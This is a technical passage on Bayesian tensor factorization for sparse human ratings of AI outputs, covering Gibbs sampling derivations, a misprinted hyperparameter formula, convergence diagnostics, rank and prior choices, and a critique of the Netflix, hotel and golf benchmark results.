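$Y$ is the set of existing scores and $\Theta$ stands for all the hyperparameters. Each setting of the unknowns makes its own prediction, and counts in proportion to its posterior probability. (Both Salakhutdinov and Mnih and Morise and colleagues print this integral with the hyperparameters weighted by their prior. The weight should be their posterior, and the sampling algorithm in both papers is designed to use the posterior.)

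There is no formula for this integral. The posterior covers thousands of unknowns that multiply each other, and its shape is complicated. But if a computer can draw $C$ sets of factors from the posterior, the average of their predictions approximates the answer:

$$p(y^*_{ijk}\mid Y) \approx \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p\left(y^*_{ijk}\mid u_i^{(c)},v_j^{(c)},m_k^{(c)}\right)$$

### Drawing one rater's factors

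BPTF-MC gets its draws by Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of all the others. The results form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. In the long run, the fraction of draws in any region of possible values approaches that region's posterior probability.

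The method is convenient here because the hard problem becomes an easy one when most of the unknowns are fixed. Hold the output and criterion factors still, and multiply them together factor by factor:

$$q_{jk} = (v_{j1}m_{k1},\; v_{j2}m_{k2},\; \ldots,\; v_{jR}m_{kR})$$

The prediction for rater $i$ is now $u_i^\top q_{jk}$, the sum of the rater's factors times known multipliers. As in alternating least squares, what remains is a linear regression with the rater's factors as the coefficients. The log density of $u_i$, given everything else, is

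$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{(j,k)}\left(y_{ijk}-u_i^\top q_{jk}\right)^2-\frac{1}{2}(u_i-\mu_U)^\top\Lambda_U(u_i-\mu_U)+\text{constant}$$

where the sum covers the cells that rater $i$ scored. Expand both squares and collect the terms that contain $u_i$:

$$-\frac{1}{2}u_i^\top\left(\Lambda_U+\alpha\sum q_{jk}q_{jk}^\top\right)u_i+u_i^\top\left(\Lambda_U\mu_U+\alpha\sum y_{ijk}\,q_{jk}\right)+\text{constant}$$

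An expression with a squared term and a linear term is the log density of a normal distribution. The matrix in the first brackets is its precision, and the mean is the inverse of that matrix times the second brackets:

$$\Lambda_i^* = \Lambda_U+\alpha\sum q_{jk}q_{jk}^\top, \qquad \mu_i^* = (\Lambda_i^*)^{-1}\left(\Lambda_U\mu_U+\alpha\sum y_{ijk}\,q_{jk}\right)$$

The precision of the distribution over a rater's taste is the sum of $\Lambda_U$ from the prior and $\alpha\, q_{jk}q_{jk}^\top$ from each score. A score adds almost nothing if its multipliers are near zero, because then the rater's taste hardly affects the score. With few informative scores, the distribution is wide and stays near $\mu_U$. As the rater gives more of them, it narrows and moves toward what those scores imply.

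### A worked update

In an example rank-1 model, a rater has two scores, 1.0 and 0.5, measured as deviations from the mean. The scores' multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The prior mean is 0, the prior precision is 1 and the noise precision is 2.

$$\Lambda^* = 1+2\,(0.8^2+0.5^2) = 2.78$$

$$\mu^* = \frac{2\,(0.8\times 1.0+0.5\times 0.5)}{2.78} = \frac{2.1}{2.78} = 0.755$$

The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2.78} = 0.60$. The sampler draws a random number from this distribution, perhaps 0.3 or 1.2, and uses it as the rater's factor until the next pass.

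Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty, gives the same centre. With the matching penalty $\lambda = 1/2 = 0.5$, the estimate is $1.05/(0.89+0.5) = 0.755$. When the other factors are fixed, the Bayesian calculation adds only the spread. In the single-score example, the MAP prediction of 0 differed from the posterior mean of 0.19 because both factors were unknown.

Now predict this rater's score in a new cell with a multiplier of 0.8. The mean is $0.8 \times 0.755 = 0.604$. The variance has one part from uncertainty about the rater and another from noise:

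$$0.8^2\times\frac{1}{2.78}+\frac{1}{2} = 0.23+0.50 = 0.73$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.85. If the rater had given ten times as many scores with the same multipliers, it would fall only to 0.73, because the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.71. A forecast of the score this person will type should include the noise, but an estimate of how they would score the output on average should leave it out, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.48.

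The multiplier is also uncertain, because it is a product of output and criterion factors that change on every pass. Suppose it is 0.4 in half the draws and 1.2 in the other half. The mean prediction is still 0.604, but the prediction's standard deviation, including noise, rises from 0.85 to 0.94. Error bars computed from one regression, with the other factors fixed at their best values, would leave out this extra uncertainty.

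### The full cycle, and an error in the printed formula

One pass of the sampler goes through every unknown in the model.

1. Draw the mean and precision of the three priors, $(\mu_U,\Lambda_U)$, $(\mu_V,\Lambda_V)$ and $(\mu_M,\Lambda_M)$, given the current factors.
2. Draw every rater's factors, given the output and criterion factors.
3. Draw every output's factors. The formula is the same, but the multipliers are now the new rater factors times the criterion factors.
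4. Draw every criterion's factors, with the new rater factors times the new output factors as multipliers.
5. Save the factors, or just the predictions for the cells of interest, and go back to the start.

The draws within a step don't depend on each other, so a computer can make them in parallel. For example, given the factors for the outputs and criteria, one rater's factors carry no information about another's, so all the raters can be drawn at once.

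Some draws rest on much more data than others. In the earlier example with 500 raters, 1,000 outputs, 3 criteria and 9,000 scores, an average rater has 18 scores, each output has 9, and each criterion has 3,000. So with everything else held fixed, the sampler can estimate the criterion factors precisely. Most of the uncertainty is about the raters and outputs.

The hyperparameter step needs the posterior for the mean and precision of a normal distribution, given $N$ draws from it. This is a standard problem, and Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, derives the answer for conjugate priors, which are priors that keep the same mathematical form after the update. Let $\bar{u}$ be the average of the $N$ raters' current factors. Their squared distances from any candidate mean $\mu$ split into two parts:

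$$\sum_i (u_i-\mu)^\top\Lambda(u_i-\mu) = \operatorname{tr}(S\Lambda)+N(\bar{u}-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\bar{u}-\mu), \qquad S=\sum_i(u_i-\bar{u})(u_i-\bar{u})^\top$$

The matrix $S$ measures the scatter around the average, and $\operatorname{tr}$ means the sum of the diagonal entries. Combining this with the prior term for $\mu$ gives another Normal-Wishart distribution, with

$$\beta^* = \beta_0+N, \qquad \nu^* = \nu_0+N, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{\beta_0\mu_0+N\bar{u}}{\beta_0+N}$$

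$$(W^*)^{-1} = W_0^{-1}+S+\frac{\beta_0 N}{\beta_0+N}(\bar{u}-\mu_0)(\bar{u}-\mu_0)^\top$$

Morise and colleagues print $\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$ in place of $S$, which measures scatter around zero and exceeds $S$ by $N\bar{u}\bar{u}^\top$. The same expression appears in Salakhutdinov and Mnih, whose model Morise and colleagues extended. The last term of the formula already accounts for the distance between the average and $\mu_0$, so the printed version treats a large average as if it were a large difference between raters.

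The printed and correct updates agree when the average factor is zero, and the error grows as the average moves away from zero. Suppose 100 raters have factors with an average of 2 and a variance of 0.25, in a rank-1 model with $\beta_0$, $\nu_0$ and $W_0$ all equal to 1. The correct update gives an expected precision of 3.4, or a variance of 0.30. The printed update gives a precision of 0.23, or a variance of 4.3. With a prior that loose, the model would barely shrink the factor of a rater with few scores towards those of the other raters, and the hierarchy would lose its main benefit.

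BPTF-MC uses raw scores from 1 to 5 and no additive terms, so some of its average factors have to be far from zero, which is when the error matters. The programs behind the published results may have used the correct formula, in which case the error is only a misprint, but a programmer who copies the formula from the paper will get the wrong posterior. A programmer can catch this kind of mistake by generating ratings from known factors, running the sampler, and checking that about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the true values.

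### Using the draws

Each saved draw is a complete set of factors, so it yields a complete table of predictions, which makes it easy to answer questions that involve several cells. The probability that a particular rater would find one output more harmless than another is estimated by the share of draws in which the first output has the higher predicted harmlessness score for that rater. An output's average score over all the raters in the data is estimated by averaging the predictions over raters within each draw, and the variation in that average between draws shows how uncertain it is. For a wider population, the average is taken over simulated raters drawn from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_U,\Lambda_U^{-1})$, which works only if the real raters resemble that population.

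The averaging must come after the multiplication, because flipping the signs of two factors leaves their product unchanged, so the posterior contains both versions. Suppose half the draws have $u = v = 1$ and half have $u = v = -1$, with a criterion factor of 1. Every draw predicts 1, but averaging the factors first would make $u$ and $v$ both zero and give a prediction of 0.

Salakhutdinov and Mnih compared how much predictions varied between draws for four Netflix users, who had rated 4, 23, 319 and 660 films. The predictions varied much more for the user with 4 ratings than for the user with 660, a difference in uncertainty that the MAP estimate doesn't show. They also plotted draws of individual factors. The distributions didn't look Gaussian, so a best fit with a symmetric error bar would have described them poorly.

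### When has the sampler run long enough?

The chain's early draws reflect its starting point more than the posterior, so researchers discard them, a step called burn-in. Salakhutdinov and Mnih started their chain at the MAP estimate and, for their plots of individual factors, discarded the first 800 draws. They judged convergence by tracking the overall size of the factors and hyperparameters, which typically settled after a few hundred draws. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb and that a chain that seems settled may still be sampling from the wrong distribution.

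Researchers can't tell from a single chain whether it has missed a region of the posterior, so they usually run several, commonly four, from different random starting points. If all the chains started at the same MAP estimate, they might agree only because none of them had moved far.

R-hat measures the agreement. For one quantity, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain, $B$ the variance of the chains' means, and $n$ the number of draws per chain. Then

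$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W+B}{W}}$$

If the chains are sampling the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and $\hat{R}$ is close to 1. Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws predict a score with means of 3.2, 3.3, 3.2 and 3.9, and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each chain. $B$ is 0.113 and $W$ is 0.09, so $\hat{R}$ is 1.5. Either the fourth chain has reached a region of the distribution that the other three missed, or they have reached one that it missed. A common rule is to accept values below 1.01.

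Successive draws in a chain also resemble each other, so 1,000 draws contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would. The effective sample size corrects for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{t\geq 1}\rho_t}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, then 1,000 draws are worth about 53. For a prediction with a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, the simulation error in its mean would be $0.3/\sqrt{53}$, or about 0.04 points. That is good enough for a mean, but the ends of a 95% interval need more draws because few of them fall there. Salakhutdinov and Mnih note that the dependence between draws doesn't matter for making predictions. This is true of the average in the long run, though strongly correlated draws take longer to get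 there.

**Both checks should use predictions rather than factors.** One chain may have a "cautious" factor in position 1 while another has it in position 2, or has it with the sign reversed. R-hat for the rater value $u_{i1}$ would then be very large even though the chains predict the same scores. The checks work better on a selection of predicted scores, including some for raters and outputs with very little data, and on any quantity the analyst plans to report, such as the difference between two AI models.

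If the chains still disagree about some predictions after long runs, the data may be the cause, as with the English-speaking and Japanese-speaking raters who rated no responses in common. A Bayesian model should give wide intervals for the scores one group would give to responses rated only by the other, but their width depends on the prior, and the sampler may take a long time to explore that range.

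Computing time was a serious concern in 2008. On a single processor core, one pass over the 100 million Netflix ratings took Salakhutdinov and Mnih 12.9 minutes with 30 factors and 220 minutes with 300 factors. Drawing a list of $R$ factors requires solving $R$ equations in $R$ unknowns, and the work grows with the cube of $R$. For a table with 9,000 scores and a rank of 3, a pass should take well under a second, so running several long chains is practical.

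### Choosing the rank

Averaging over many fits reduces the harm from using too many factors. A MAP estimate gives an unnecessary factor a single value, which can fit noise, while in the posterior that factor takes many values that largely cancel when averaged. Salakhutdinov and Mnih used up to 300 factors on the Netflix data without predictions getting worse, and concluded that the Bayesian approach doesn't require limiting the model's complexity to suit the amount of data. But those users had given about 200 ratings each on average, so the result may not hold for people who have read only four stories.

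The rank also changes the prior in BPTF-MC. With $\nu_0 = R$ and $W_0$ the identity, the expected precision of each factor is $R$, so the prior favors smaller values for each factor when the model has more of them. Comparing rank 2 with rank 6 therefore also compares two different priors.

Most researchers choose the rank by cross-validation, according to *Joint Bayesian Parameter and Model Order Estimation for Low-Rank Probability Mass Tensors* (Chege, Yeredor and Haardt, 2024). Others use criteria such as AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit and penalize each parameter. Both approaches require fitting the model once per candidate rank and can miss the best rank if it isn't among the candidates.

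Chege and colleagues instead start with more components than they expect to need. Their prior favours solutions in which a few components carry most of the weight, and the algorithm deletes those whose weight falls below a threshold. Their model describes tables of probabilities, whose entries can't be negative and must add up to one, so it doesn't apply directly to ratings with normal noise. They mention similar shrinkage priors in other Bayesian tensor models. For ratings, one could give each factor its own precision, estimated from the data, so that unneeded factors shrink towards zero.

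With small tables it is simple enough to try ranks from 1 to 5 or so. The test should hide whole evaluations, as before, but a Bayesian model deserves a measure that takes its uncertainty into account. The log predictive density does this. For a hidden score $y^*$, it is the logarithm of the average density that the draws assigned to the true value:

$$\ln\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathcal{N}\left(y^*\mid\hat{y}^{(c)},\alpha^{-1}\right)\right]$$

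Suppose two models both predict 3.5, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 1. The first assigns twice as much density as the second to a true score of 3.5, but less than half as much to a true score of 4.5. In either case, both models have the same RMSE.

### How much the priors matter

The noise precision has the most visible effect. A value of 2 means that a person's scores vary around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.71 points, even if the factors are known perfectly. This value may not suit AI ratings. The table shows the worked update with other values.

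| Noise precision $\alpha$ | Noise (standard deviation) | Rater factor | Prediction for the new cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 ± 0.73 | 0.44 ± 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 ± 0.60 | 0.60 ± 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 ± 0.47 | 0.74 ± 0.62 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. If the true noise has a standard deviation of one point and the analyst sets $\alpha$ to 4, the intervals are about half as wide as they should be, and the model shrinks the raters' estimates too little.

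Estimating the precision, as Xiong and colleagues did, takes one more step per pass. With a gamma prior with shape $a_0$ and rate $b_0$, and $n$ scores with current errors $e_{ijk}$, the new draw is

$$\alpha \sim \text{Gamma}\left(a_0+\frac{n}{2},\; b_0+\frac{1}{2}\sum e_{ijk}^2\right)$$

With thousands of scores, this prior will hardly matter. A single $\alpha$ still assumes that all raters are equally consistent and all criteria equally noisy, which is doubtful when some criteria are vaguer than others.

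The hyperprior for the criteria deserves more attention than the one for raters, which has little effect when there are 500 raters. A typical AI dataset has only three criteria, which at rank 3 have nine factor values in total. The model uses these to estimate nine hyperparameters, namely the three entries of a mean and the six distinct entries of a precision matrix. The posterior for these hyperparameters will depend heavily on the hyperprior, in which $\nu_0 = 3$ counts as much as the three criteria do. The problem was milder for the hotel data, which had seven criteria including the overall rating, and for the golf data, which had eight.

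A simpler prior may work better for so few criteria. Salakhutdinov and Mnih also tried a model with one unknown precision shared by all user factors and another shared by all film factors. It beat the MAP estimate, but the full model did better than both. With three criteria, the data can support little more than one unknown precision for the criterion factors. The factors themselves are still well determined, because each criterion has thousands of scores.

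Setting $\mu_0$ to zero is also awkward for scores that run from 1 to 5, because factors drawn from this prior could easily imply an average score of −2. Subtracting the mean and including additive terms makes zero a sensible centre, and those terms also have normal conditional distributions, so they fit into the same cycle. A quick check on all these choices is to draw factors from the priors, generate fake scores and see whether they look like scores people might give. No prior will keep a model with normal noise between 1 and 5 or make it predict whole numbers. That requires a likelihood for ordered categories, which a later section describes.

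An analyst can test sensitivity to the prior by rerunning the analysis with a few reasonable priors and comparing the results that matter. If two outputs swap ranks when $\nu_0$ goes from 3 to 6, the data don't determine their order.

### Other ways to compute the posterior

Gibbs sampling is easy for BPTF-MC because every conditional distribution has a known form, but many useful changes to the model destroy this property. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is more flexible because it needs only a formula for the density. It uses the slope of the log posterior to move all the unknowns at once, often a long way in one step. It also works better when unknowns are strongly correlated, as they are here, because a larger rater factor can compensate for a smaller output factor. Gibbs sampling changes one factor while holding the other fixed, so it moves in small steps when the two are strongly correlated.

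The programming language Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by default, so the analyst only has to write down the model, not derive any updates. *Probabilistic Factor Analysis Methods*, a Stan tutorial, starts with a single normal distribution and works up to tensor factorization. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't stop factors from swapping places, and it can't directly sample discrete unknowns, such as which of two groups a rater belongs to. Each step also requires computing the slope of the log posterior several times over the whole dataset. The method works well for thousands of scores and a complicated likelihood, while Gibbs sampling is better for millions of scores and the plain model.

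Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. This turns the problem back into optimization and avoids sampling. Chege and colleagues use it, and accept an approximate answer, because MCMC often takes a lot of computation and its convergence has to be checked carefully.

The most common variational approximation treats groups of unknowns, such as the rater factors and the output factors, as independent. Salakhutdinov and Mnih consider this unreasonable, citing the fact that their MCMC model improved on the MAP estimate by a much larger margin than earlier variational models had. The comparison is indirect because other researchers built those models, but the concern has a clear theoretical basis. If two normally distributed unknowns have a correlation of 0.9, the usual independent approximation gives each only 19% of its true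 variance, so the intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. The predicted scores can still be good because errors in the two factors partly offset each other when the factors are multiplied.

For a table of a few thousand AI ratings, sampling is fast enough that there is little reason to accept the overconfident intervals from variational inference. Variational inference is more useful when there are many millions of scores, when new ratings arrive constantly and the model has to be refitted every few minutes, or when an analyst wants to screen a dozen ranks quickly before running the sampler on the best two.

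## Does the Bayesian version predict better than a point estimate?

Sampling from the posterior takes more computation and more checking than a single penalized fit. The usual argument for the extra effort is that sampling predicts hidden scores more accurately. The experiments behind this claim used consumer ratings of films, hotels and golf courses.

### The Netflix comparison

Most of these experiments measure accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true scores. RMSE is in rating points.

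Salakhutdinov and Mnih fitted matrix factorization to the Netflix data both by MAP estimation and by sampling. The data contained about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users. Netflix had withheld another 2.8 million ratings and reported the RMSE of submitted predictions on half of them without revealing which half.

| Factors | RMSE, MAP estimate | RMSE, Bayesian | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
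| 30 | 0.9188 | 0.9029 | 1.73% |
| 40 | 0.9170 | 0.9002 | 1.83% |
| 60 | 0.9185 | 0.8989 | 2.13% |
| 150 | 0.9211 | 0.8965 | 2.67% |
| 300 | 0.9265 | 0.8954 | 3.36% |

With 1.4 million test ratings, the standard error of each RMSE is only about 0.0005, so the differences aren't due to luck in which ratings Netflix withheld. But the last column overstates the benefit at high ranks. About half of the growth in that column comes from the MAP model getting worse, and someone using MAP could stop at 40 factors. The best Bayesian model has an RMSE of 0.8954, which is 2.4% lower than the best MAP model's 0.9170. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, so MAP factorization improved on it by 3.6% and Bayesian factorization by 5.9%.

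The benefit of the Bayesian version depends on how many films a person has rated. Salakhutdinov and Mnih grouped users by their number of ratings and compared the Bayesian model with a MAP point estimate whose predictions were limited to the 1-to-5 range. The Bayesian model was considerably more accurate for users with few ratings and about as accurate for users with many.

This is encouraging for AI ratings, because most people rate few outputs. However, the average Netflix film had over 5,600 ratings, so the model could estimate a film's factors precisely even when the user had rated few films. When an AI output has only three ratings, its factors are uncertain as well as the rater's. Averaging over the uncertainty may then help more, but there is also less data to predict from.

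Xiong and colleagues tested their temporal tensor model on problems including sales prediction and film recommendation, and concluded that it was superior. That conclusion is mainly about the value of adding time. The Netflix comparison is better evidence about averaging, because the MAP and Bayesian models use the same formula for a rating.

### How much of the gain is tuning?

A Bayesian model can also predict better than a MAP model because the MAP model was poorly tuned. A MAP model needs a penalty, a rank, a step size and a stopping point, and a poor choice of any of them raises its error. The Bayesian model learns how strongly to shrink from the data, so careless tuning raises its error less.

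The Netflix figures show how much such choices matter. In an early test with 30 factors, the MAP model had an RMSE of 0.9174 on a separate validation set, and the Bayesian model had 0.8994. Using an S-shaped function to keep the MAP model's predictions between 1 and 5 lowered its error to 0.9097. This simple change closed 43% of the gap without any averaging. Salakhutdinov and Mnih's later comparison of different ranks gives 0.9154 for a MAP model of the same size, presumably because it was better tuned.

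Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found a more extreme case in Movielens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings. For five years, researchers had published new methods that seemed to beat standard ones. Rendle and colleagues carefully set up plain matrix factorization, and it beat the published results of every new method. They also recount how much effort the Netflix Prize community needed to get good results from simple methods. They conclude that reported improvements over baselines are questionable unless they come from a standardized benchmark on which many researchers have tuned the baselines extensively.

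By this standard, the Netflix result is fairly good evidence, because the benchmark was public, Netflix computed the scores, and Salakhutdinov and Mnih tuned their penalties on validation data. A comparison on data that few others have studied needs more scrutiny.

### The hotel and golf experiments

The main test of BPTF-MC is of that kind. Morise and colleagues used customer reviews of hotels on Rakuten Travel and golf courses on GORA, both services of the Japanese company Rakuten. Reviewers gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 and rated several criteria, such as a hotel's location, meals and bath. The table below compares these datasets with the short-story ratings described earlier.

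| | Hotels | Golf courses | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 881 | 8,366 | 115 |
| Items | 5,098 | 1,220 | 200 |
| Evaluations | 16,993 | 62,115 | 441 |
| Share of rater-item pairs evaluated | 0.38% | 0.61% | 1.9% |
| Evaluations per rater | 19.3 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Evaluations per item | 3.3 | 50.9 | 2.2 |
| Criteria, including overall | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The share of rater-item pairs evaluated is a poor guide to how hard the ratings are to predict. The hotel table is emptier than the short-story table, but each of its raters evaluated five times as many items. Each hotel had about as many evaluations as an AI output usually gets, while golf courses had far more. AI ratings typically provide little information about both the rater and the item, and neither the hotel nor the golf dataset is that sparse on both.

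Morise and colleagues compared five methods, which differ in how they are fitted and what scores they use.

| | Point estimate | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating only | Matrix factorization, with and without additive terms | Bayesian matrix factorization |
| All criteria | Tensor factorization | BPTF-MC |

They hid a random 10% of each dataset and predicted the overall ratings. They call the hidden part 10% of the "items", but they probably mean evaluations, because a factorization can't distinguish between hotels that nobody has rated. If so, the tests used about 1,700 hotel evaluations and 6,200 golf evaluations.

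On both datasets, Bayesian matrix factorization had a lower RMSE than ordinary matrix factorization, and BPTF-MC had a lower RMSE than the tensor model fitted as a point estimate. BPTF-MC also beat the methods that used only overall ratings. Morise and colleagues say that the Bayesian methods did "much better" than the point estimates, but they show the results only in bar charts without numerical values.

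The vertical axes of these charts don't start at zero. They run from 0.68 to 0.80 for hotels and from 0.69 to 0.76 for golf, so the bars exaggerate the differences between methods. On the hotel chart, the bar for an RMSE of 0.70 would be a fifth as long as the bar for 0.78, though the error would be only about 10% smaller. Since all the bars fit within these ranges, the best and worst methods differ by at most 0.12 points for hotels and 0.07 for golf.

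The charts have no error bars, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the test with a different random 10%. If the errors are roughly normal, an RMSE computed from $n$ predictions has a standard error of about

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

This is about 0.013 for the hotel test and 0.007 for the golf test, so differences of several hundredths of a point would be hard to attribute to chance. The methods also rank in the same order on both datasets. BPTF-MC therefore probably predicted these ratings better than the tensor model it was compared with.

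### Was it the averaging?

The tensor models differ in how they regularize the factors, as well as in whether they average over the posterior. The penalty in the point-estimate version pulls every factor towards zero, while BPTF-MC pulls each hotel's factors towards those of the average hotel. This difference could matter a lot when ratings run from 1 to 5.

Suppose three people rate a hotel 4, and the rater and criterion factors multiply to 1 in each case. With a rank-1 model and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ that pulls towards zero, the point estimate for the hotel is $12/(3+0.5) = 3.43$. If the penalty pulled towards an average hotel with a factor of 3.8 instead, the estimate would be $(12 + 0.5 \times 3.8)/3.5 = 3.97$. In a real fit, the other factors can grow to compensate, but pulling towards zero would still lower the estimates for hotels with few ratings more than for hotels with many.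 A point estimate with a learned centre, or with additive terms, would avoid most of this problem without sampling.

Morise and colleagues included additive terms in one of their matrix models but in neither tensor model, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of averaging over the posterior from that of a better-centred prior. On the Netflix data, even Salakhutdinov and Mnih's simpler Bayesian model, whose prior was centred on zero, predicted better than the MAP estimate. Averaging probably improves the hotel predictions too, but it may account for only part of the gain.

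Morise and colleagues also don't report the penalty they used for the point estimates or how they chose it. If the unreported rank was high, the point estimates would be the most likely to overfit, as point estimates did with 300 factors on the Netflix data.

### Predicting the average user

Morise and colleagues also tested BPTF-MC on a task closer to what AI evaluators want to do, which is estimate what people in general think of an item from a few people's ratings. They kept only the busiest raters and the most-rated items, with thresholds of 15 evaluations for hotels and 30 for golf courses, which left 76 hotels and 519 golf courses. They treated each item's average rating as its true value.

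They then added to the data an imaginary "average user" whose ratings were these averages. The models trained on the average user's ratings for 80% of the items and predicted the other 20%, using the ratings of two to five randomly selected real people. BPTF-MC had a lower error than the point-estimate tensor model on both datasets, and it performed "better (or similar)" compared with Bayesian matrix factorization. In this test, the Bayesian fit therefore helped more consistently than using several criteria did.

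The hotel result rests on only about 15 hotels (20% of 76), so an RMSE of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Comparisons between methods are more precise than that because all were tested on the same hotels, but the published charts don't give enough information to tell how much more. The golf test, with about 104 courses, is more informative.

The true values also include the ratings of the people used to predict them. If individual ratings scatter around an item's average with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $k$ ratings differs from the average of all $n$ ratings by a typical amount of

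$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{n}}$$

With five known users out of 15, the error is $0.37\sigma$. Measured against the opinion of a large population, it would be $0.45\sigma$, so the overlap makes the error of a simple average of five ratings look about 18% smaller than it is. The overlap helps all the methods, but it may have helped the point estimates more than the Bayesian models, because a model scores better if it reproduces the known users' random errors.

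The most important omission is the simple average. Morise and colleagues describe averaging as the simplest way to combine ratings, but it isn't one of the five methods they tested. It might have predicted best on the golf data. If individual ratings scatter around a course's average by no more than one point, an average of five ratings would miss the full average by at most about 0.45 points. The golf chart's axis starts at 0.45, so every method had at least that much error. Either the known users hadn't all rated every test course, or the factorization models did no better than a plain average of five ratings.

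The models also needed the true averages for 80% of the items to learn how the average user relates to the known users. A team with three ratings per AI output doesn't have these averages, and would first have to collect many ratings for a sample of outputs. The approach in the previous section, averaging a model's predictions over all the raters within each posterior draw, needs no such sample, but Morise and colleagues didn't test it.

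### Rival models for several criteria

*BPMR* (Wang and Wang, 2019) models the same kind of data differently. BPTF-MC assumes that, given the factors, the errors on different criteria are independent. BPMR instead treats all of a person's scores for a hotel as one list and learns how the errors vary together. It also trains on comparisons, so that hotels a person rated highly rank above those they rated lower or never rated.

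Wang and Wang fit Bayesian Probabilistic Multivariate Ranking (BPMR) by maximizing the posterior, which gives a point estimate. A model called "Bayesian" in this literature may therefore have priors without averaging over the posterior.

Wang and Wang used 1,057,217 TripAdvisor evaluations of 17,257 hotels. For each user, they mixed the hotels in the test set with randomly chosen ones to make a list of 150, then ranked the list with each method. They scored the rankings with NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. For the top ten positions, BPMR scored 0.212, a simpler ranking method that treats each criterion separately scored 0.198, and an ordinary probabilistic tensor factorization scored 0.107.

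Tensor factorization appears to do much worse in this test, and Wang and Wang cite Morise and colleagues as one of the sources for that baseline. But they describe the baseline as a traditional CP model and don't mention sampling, so the result may not apply to BPTF-MC. The test also counted every randomly added hotel as irrelevant, so a method could do well by guessing which hotels a person had visited. The ranking methods learned from data on those visits, while the tensor factorization used only the ratings. People evaluating AI usually assign outputs to raters, so a method would have no comparable choices to guess.

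BPMR's advantage was largest for people with few evaluations and smaller for those with more than 160. Learning how the criteria vary together seems to help most when a person's scores are scarce. Salakhutdinov and Mnih found something similar for averaging over the posterior.

### Accurate predictions can have bad error bars

RMSE doesn't measure the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates, so even a fair comparison of RMSE couldn't show that the intervals from BPTF-MC are trustworthy. Those intervals are a large part of the reason for using BPTF-MC.

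A model's 95% intervals are calibrated if they contain the truth about 95% of the time. Interval coverage, the fraction of hidden scores that fall inside their intervals, tests this directly. With 500 independent hidden scores, the standard error of the coverage is about one percentage point, so even a test of this size can detect intervals that are far too narrow.

A model could reach 95% coverage overall with intervals that are too wide for raters with many scores and too narrow for new raters, so it helps to compute coverage separately for raters and outputs with different amounts of data. The log score is also useful. It is the average, over all the hidden scores, of the log predictive density from the previous section. On average, a model gets its best log score when its predictive density reflects its true uncertainty.

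Here are three models with normal errors centred on zero and the same RMSE of 0.9. They differ only in the standard deviation they assign to each prediction.

| Stated standard deviation | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 72% | −1.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | −1.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 99.9% | −1.50 |

Higher log scores are better. The model with a stated standard deviation of 0.9 has errors of about that size, and it typically assigns about 1.7 times as much density to the true score as the overconfident model does.

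Neither Salakhutdinov and Mnih nor Morise and colleagues report coverage or log scores. The Netflix intervals may be too narrow, because the fixed noise precision corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.71 points, while the RMSE was about 0.90. For a user and film with many ratings, the factors add little uncertainty, so the model's 95% interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the prediction. If the RMSE for such cases were also 0.90, that interval would contain only 88% of the ratings. The errors on the hotel and golf data were closer to 0.71, so the same setting may have suited those better.

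Wang and Wang (2020), in *Directional Multivariate Ranking*, came closer to testing uncertainty. They fitted two versions of a multi-criteria model to TripAdvisor ratings, one that learned how the criteria vary together and one that assumed they were independent. Each version predicted which of two hotels a person had rated higher on each criterion. The two were almost equally accurate, at 83.8% for the first and 82.9% for the second. Wang and Wang then divided the predictions into ten groups by the model's confidence. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence in the first version, but there was no clear relation in the second. The test doesn't show whether predictions made with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time.

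Coverage of hidden scores is also limited, because it tests intervals for a single person's rating, and those intervals mostly reflect noise. Testing an interval for an output's average score in a population requires outputs with many ratings, so that the average is known fairly well. A researcher can then fit the model to two or three ratings per output and count how often the interval contains the average of the rest.

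A point estimate can have error bars too. The simplest method is to measure its typical error on hidden scores and attach that error to every prediction. The Bayesian version should be able to do better by giving wider intervals to predictions for raters and outputs with less data, and a log score would show whether it does.

### Evidence from AI evaluation

Recent work on AI evaluation gives some indirect support for Bayesian methods with sparse data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute for evaluations that are expensive to run and have a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to larger groups. It fits hierarchical generalized linear models, which are regressions for outcomes such as pass or fail. The effects of individual tasks or AI models share a prior, so estimates for those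 with little data shrink towards the rest, as they do for raters in BPTF-MC. Unlike BPTF-MC, these regressions add effects together instead of multiplying latent factors.

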